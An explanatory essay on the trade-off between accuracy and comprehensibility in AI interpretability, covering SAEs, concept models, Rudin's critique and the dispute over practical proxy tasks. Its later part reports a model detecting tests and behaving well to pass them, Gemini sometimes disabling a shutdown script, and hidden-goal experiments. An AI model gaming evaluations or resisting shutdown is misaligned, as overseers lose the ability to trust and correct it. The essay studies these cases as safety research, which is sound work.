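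The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants a snow detector, but it does matter to anyone who treats the list of features as an account of what the model represents. They can train several SAEs and match their features, much as planted-feature benchmarks match learned features to known ones. This takes more computing but no labels. Agreement between the SAEs would not prove that the model represents those features, since SAEs of the same design may share the same errors.

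## When accuracy and comprehensibility pull apart

SAE training and LIME both penalise error and complexity. LIME minimises an explanation's error L(f, g, π) plus its complexity Ω(g). Error and complexity have no common unit, so anyone who uses such a formula has to decide how much error to accept for a given reduction in complexity.

### The price of a concept

Suppose an evaluator measures error as the share of the model's outputs that an explanation fails to match, and adds a penalty k for each concept:

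cost = (1 − share of outputs matched) + k × number of concepts.

Explanation A uses 3 concepts and matches 82% of the outputs, while explanation B uses 40 and matches 95%. If each explanation's score is its error rate plus a penalty of k per concept, with lower scores being better, A scores 0.18 + 3k and B scores 0.05 + 40k. A ranks higher when k is above 0.13/37, or about 0.0035, and B ranks higher when k is below it, so the ranking depends on the evaluator's choice of k.

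Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, interprets this kind of penalty as the accuracy we would give up to remove one term, so a penalty of 0.01 means giving up one percentage point. With that penalty, A is clearly better than B. The table adds two more invented explanations and marks the lowest value in each column.

| Explanation | Concepts | Outputs matched | Cost at k = 0.001 | Cost at k = 0.005 | Cost at k = 0.02 |
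|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 82% | 0.183 | 0.195 | **0.240** |
| B | 40 | 95% | **0.090** | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| C | 12 | 92% | 0.092 | **0.140** | 0.320 |
| D | 8 | 84% | 0.168 | 0.200 | 0.320 |

With a gradual penalty, D never wins, because it beats A only if k is below 0.004 and beats C only if k is above 0.02. But Ribeiro and colleagues used a cap in their own experiments. Any explanation with more words or image patches than the cap allowed had infinite complexity, and only error counted among the rest. A cap of ten rules out B and C, so D wins. They chose the cap themselves, setting it at ten patches when they explained the Inception network, and left other values to future work.

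Studies of readers could inform the choice. For example, the 32-concept limit from the earlier experiment with scene classifiers would rule out B. But how much effort a concept takes also depends on what the reader already knows. *Position* (2025), a paper that treats interpretability as a communication problem, proposes teaching people new concepts before using them in an explanation. This would lower k for those readers without changing the explanation.

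### Topic models that predict well and read badly

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) reported an early case in which better predictions came with less readable results. The study examined topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and one topic might give high probabilities to "film", "theater" and "director". Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words in new documents, and assumed that the topics would make sense to people.

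Chang and colleagues tested this assumption with a task called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words from a topic, added a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffled them. Most people can quickly find the intruder among "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic's own words don't belong together, people have to guess. Eight online workers judged each set, and the score was the share who picked the intruder. In a second task, workers saw the beginning of a document and four topics, and picked the topic that didn't belong.

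The researchers compared three topic models on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model (CTM), which learns which topics tend to occur together, was usually best at predicting the words in new documents. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, those words ranked 852nd on average in its list of likely words, compared with 930th and 945th for the other two models. But people found the intruders in its topics least often. Increasing the number of topics also improved prediction, yet Chang and colleagues concluded that the finer topics were less useful to people.

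The CTM predicted best in only three of the six combinations of text collection and number of topics, judged by the probability it gave to the words that appeared. Its correlated topics may also have made the intrusion test harder. The intruder for one topic could come from a closely related one, which would make it hard to spot even if the topic made sense.

### Setting faithfulness and understandability separately

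The topics are part of the model, so Chang and colleagues compared readability with the accuracy of the model. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, examined the accuracy of explanations instead. Their method converts an image classifier's activations into concept scores and then converts those scores into the classifier's outputs. It minimises

λ₁ × mismatch with the classifier's outputs + λ₂ × mismatch with the concept labels.

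The user chooses how strict each requirement is. For faithfulness, the explanation can match the classifier's scores for every class or only its final answer. For understandability, concept scores can be any number, a probability, or yes or no. Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that yes-or-no scores are easiest to understand.

Researchers explained a scene classifier using 16 or 32 concepts. The table shows how far the explanation's outputs were from the classifier's when the explanation had to match the scores for every class, so lower numbers are better.

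| Concept scores | Indoor or outdoor | 16 groups of scenes | Individual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 | 4.12 |
| Any number | 0.93 | 1.26 | 2.20 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that making an explanation more understandable makes it less faithful, though the pattern was not perfectly regular. For indoor and outdoor scenes, probabilities gave a distance of 6.79, worse than either of the other formats.

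Part of the difference may also come from leakage, because a concept score that can take any value may carry information about other things in the picture, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge. The two rows also differ in that the yes/no explanations used labels from human annotators, while the others used scores computed from the classifier's activations. The study had no human readers, so the ranking of the formats by understandability remains an assumption.

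Changing the settings also changed which concepts the explanation used. When the explanation used yes/no concepts and had to match every class score, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow, and building counted as evidence against it. When the explanation had to match only the final answer, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. For individual scenes, the ten most important concepts under two different settings typically shared only one. Some of this variation arose because the researchers removed correlated concepts separately for each format, so each format started from a different list. Still, someone who asks for a simpler explanation may get a different account of the model rather than a shorter version of the same one.

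### Measuring reliance on a side channel

Some concept bottleneck models recover accuracy by sending unnamed information to the answer through a side channel, which makes them harder to interpret. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured this cost in October 2025 by switching the side channel off. They replaced its contents with values that don't depend on the input, such as an average over the training data, and checked whether the answer stayed the same:

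sidechannel independence score = E[1{y(x) = ȳ(x)}].

Here y(x) is the model's normal answer for input x, and ȳ(x) is its answer with the side channel off. The score is the share of inputs where the two answers match, so if switching off the side channel changes 40 of 100 answers, the score is 0.6. Debot and Marra say that a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs has a 95% confidence interval of 58–62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56–64%.

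The score can also guide training. Debot and Marra add a penalty to the usual training objective, equal to β times the difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. β sets how heavily training penalizes the use of unnamed information, much as k sets the penalty for each concept.

They tested several designs on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on the addition task, where knowing the two digits is enough. With the penalty, designs that could compute complex functions of the concepts solved the addition task almost without the side channel. On CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient, less reliance on the side channel generally meant lower accuracy, though the drop was sometimes small. The most accurate version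 of one simple design reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also shifted the largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

Debot and Marra also show that two kinds of interpretability can conflict. A model has representation interpretability if its answers depend only on named concepts, and functional interpretability if a person can follow the calculation from its inputs to its answer. Suppose the answer is the XOR of two concepts. A weighted sum is easy to follow but can't compute XOR from the two concepts alone. It can if the side channel supplies "first but not second" and "second but not first", but then the answer depends on unnamed information. A neural network could compute XOR from the concepts alone, but its calculation would be hard to follow.

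The score is reliable only if the concepts match their names. A model could therefore get a perfect score by encoding the extra information in the exact values of its concept scores instead of in the side channel.

### The case against a necessary trade-off

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. She argues that when such data is carefully prepared, complicated models often predict no better than simple ones.

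The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules did about as well. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Longer forms also create more opportunities for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

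COMPAS is an imperfect test of whether complexity improves accuracy. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it might be easy to interpret if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition provides better evidence. Its organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but an interpretable model performed just as well.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason why accurate simple models may be common. When data are limited, many models usually fit them almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't prove that one exists, and the search can be hard.

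Interpretability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, reported in October 2025 that the two properties can rise together in image networks. They converted each network's activations into scores for a library of concepts, kept only the strongest scores, and trained a linear classifier on them. They then calculated

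accuracy retention = accuracy from the concept scores / accuracy from the original activations.

Their interpretability score is the area under the curve of this ratio as they keep fewer concepts. Across 14 networks, the more accurate ones generally had higher scores, especially within the same family. For example, the large version of a network called ViT was 87.99% accurate on ImageNet and retained 98.70% of that accuracy, while the smaller version was 80.58% accurate and retained 97.42%.

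Within any one network, however, using fewer concepts lowered accuracy. But a better network loses less accuracy for any given number of concepts.

The score measures how much useful information the conversion preserves, not whether anyone understands the result. Like the ratio of accuracies with few and many labels, it can be high when both accuracies are low, as Shen and colleagues observed early in training. Random concept names can also support accurate classification, so a high score alone is little evidence that the network uses the named concepts.

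Shen and colleagues also trained networks further with an extra objective that rewards accurate classification from a few learned directions. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.66% to as much as 77.36%. But in a separate comparison of settings, its accuracy was 76.62% when the objective kept every direction and 76.67% when the objective kept only a tenth. Much of the gain therefore doesn't seem to come from using fewer directions.

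These findings are easier to reconcile once it is clear what each source means by accuracy.

| Source | What has to be accurate | Measure of comprehensibility | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | The model, at predicting text | People's success at finding intruders | Often in conflict |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | The explanation, at matching the classifier | Format of the concept scores | Mostly in conflict |
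| Debot and Marra | The model, at its task | Independence from the side channel | Partly in conflict |
| Rudin | The model, at its task | Simple form, such as a few rules | Often no conflict |
| Shen and colleagues | The model, at its task | Accuracy retained by concepts | Rise together across networks |

Rudin's claim is about choosing a model. A three-rule model is its own explanation, so it needs no second model to imitate it. Rudin sees the conflict as unavoidable for someone who already has a black box, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the black box. Rudin would also reject both A and B for important decisions, because an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and readers can't tell when it is wrong.

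*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses a more pessimistic view, that faithful explanations must become too complex to be useful as systems grow more complex. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, whose complexity doesn't deter biologists. This is a good reason to keep trying, but being able to inspect every part of a system doesn't guarantee that the system has a short, accurate description.

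### How each measure can be gamed

People who optimise a proxy can raise its score without improving what the proxy is meant to measure. This problem, known as Goodhart's law, affects measures of comprehensibility and accuracy differently.

A count of concepts is easy to game by renaming. Someone could define "wolf-like scene" as the 40-concept rule in explanation B and count it as one concept. The total penalty would fall from 0.05 + 40k to 0.05 + k, but a reader would still have to learn all 40 concepts to understand the new one.

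Scoring explanations by how well they agree with human ones favors plausible explanations. If a developer trained an explanation method on this score, its heat maps could highlight the animal's head for any husky classifier, whatever the classifier relied on.

Even a method with no such training can look better than it is if researchers show only its most convincing results. Rudin gives the example of heat maps for a picture of a Siberian husky. The map for "Siberian husky" highlights the dog and looks sensible, but the map for "transverse flute" is almost identical. A reader who saw only the first map would not realise how little it explains.

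Agreement with the model's outputs has the opposite weakness, because an explanation that nobody can read can still score well. If agreement is the only criterion, the best explanation is a complete copy of the model. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation based on race could match most of the predictions even though the model never used race. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

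Developers can also use leakage to game tests of whether a concept matters. They can game tests of data efficiency with explanations that teach the task rather than how the model works.

Plausibility and faithfulness therefore conflict whenever a model reasons differently from people. One reply is that comparison with human reasons is legitimate when researchers want to know whether a model reasons as people do. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a model relies on the same signs of disease as its doctors, and a cognitive scientist may want to know whether a network processes sentences as people do.

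The reply is sound, but it concerns the model rather than the explanation. Researchers need a faithful explanation before they can compare the model's reasons with people's. If the husky classifier relies on snow and people rely on the dog's head, low agreement correctly shows that they use different features. Choosing an explanation because it agrees with people would hide this difference.

### The dispute over practical tasks

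In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on nearly complete reverse-engineering of neural networks (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). It proposed instead to choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure progress by success on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they had moved closer to that goal.

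One reason was the team's experience with SAEs. For much of 2024, it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, which balances error against complexity. Scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it needed to be. They learned more from testing predictions about whether SAEs would be useful. For example, they expected probes on SAE features to outperform ordinary probes when the data was unfamiliar, but mostly found that they did not. They still regard SAEs as useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

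Another reason was Anthropic's success with a technique called steering. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, and the measured rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simpler method. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may also have contained concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour, but they doubt this.

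They recommend trying the simplest method first, including methods that don't look inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning, without needing to analyze its activations, and found that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

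A practical task can test understanding. Nanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The task can also be as simple as making a prediction from a hypothesis and checking it. Nanda and colleagues warn that these tasks can be gamed too. For example, a lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception.

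One reader objected that nobody could have planned discoveries like Newton's or Darwin's by working backwards from their uses. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and say their team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they think too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. They suggest exploring for a limited time, often about two weeks, then checking whether the results help with a real task.

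Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that behaviour alone often can't distinguish between hypotheses, for example about whether a model is secretly scheming. Understanding why a safety method works also helps researchers judge whether it will work on future models, whereas someone who fixes software by changing settings at random can't know when the fault will return.

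Gao agrees that research needs measurable progress, but proposes different measures. One replaces a model's real activations with activations predicted from written explanations and checks whether the model still performs as well. An explanation has to be both readable and accurate to pass. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent according to an explanation. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour should not change. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to make progress on weaker tests and gradually tighten them.

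Gao cites progress on simpler circuits as a reason for optimism. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven, because the team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. One reader replied to the post that people can never fully understand a model, because to be certain of even one answer about it, they would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it.

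Critics of the practical approach have also questioned what success on a task proves. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that interpretability has two measures of progress, what researchers have learned about how a model works and whether they have improved a chosen result. Methods that use a model's internals take more resources than methods that don't, but the practical approach compares both on results alone. Researchers may then abandon work that teaches them something but doesn't outperform a simple method. Yogesh would count a real discovery about how a model represents or computes something as progress even if no score improved.

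The DeepMind proposal partly answers this objection because it counts a confirmed prediction as a practical task. But the research is also meant to serve a larger safety goal, so it would still be hard for a discovery with no foreseeable use to qualify. Potts, writing before the dispute, recognised a similar risk. He thought favouring methods that improve models could narrow the field, but still considered this approach a good bet.

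Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, objects that the proposal doesn't define a concrete task precisely enough. Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments. A complete definition would specify:

- the possible states of the world (toxic data or not)
- the available actions (flag the model or not)
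- the information the auditor receives, such as the model's outputs and SAE feature descriptions
- the rule for scoring each decision
- how often each state occurs and how the information relates to it.

Researchers can then calculate the scores of two ideal reasoners, one who uses all the information and one who knows only how common toxic training is. The difference is the most that the information could contribute. For example, if half the models had toxic training, the reasoner who knows only that would be right 50% of the time. If using all the information would raise this only to 55%, a disappointing result is only weak evidence against the explanation, because even perfect use of the information could add only five points. If it would raise the score to 95%, the same result would be much stronger evidence against the explanation.

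Hullman argues that switching explanation methods usually doesn't change this ceiling, because an explanation only rearranges information already present in the model's inputs and outputs. This argument holds if the ideal reasoner already has everything the explanation was computed from. It may not hold in the toxicity example, because the auditor doesn't know how the model was trained, and the model's activations may contain evidence about this that its outputs don't. A description of those activations could then raise the ceiling.

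Hullman would measure progress in both auditors' beliefs and their actions. Besides asking auditors whether to flag a model, researchers can ask how likely they think it is that the training data was toxic, and compare that estimate with the ideal reasoner's. An auditor who estimates well but decides poorly has extracted the relevant information but failed to apply it. If the estimate is also poor, the explanation may not have conveyed that information in a form the auditor could use.
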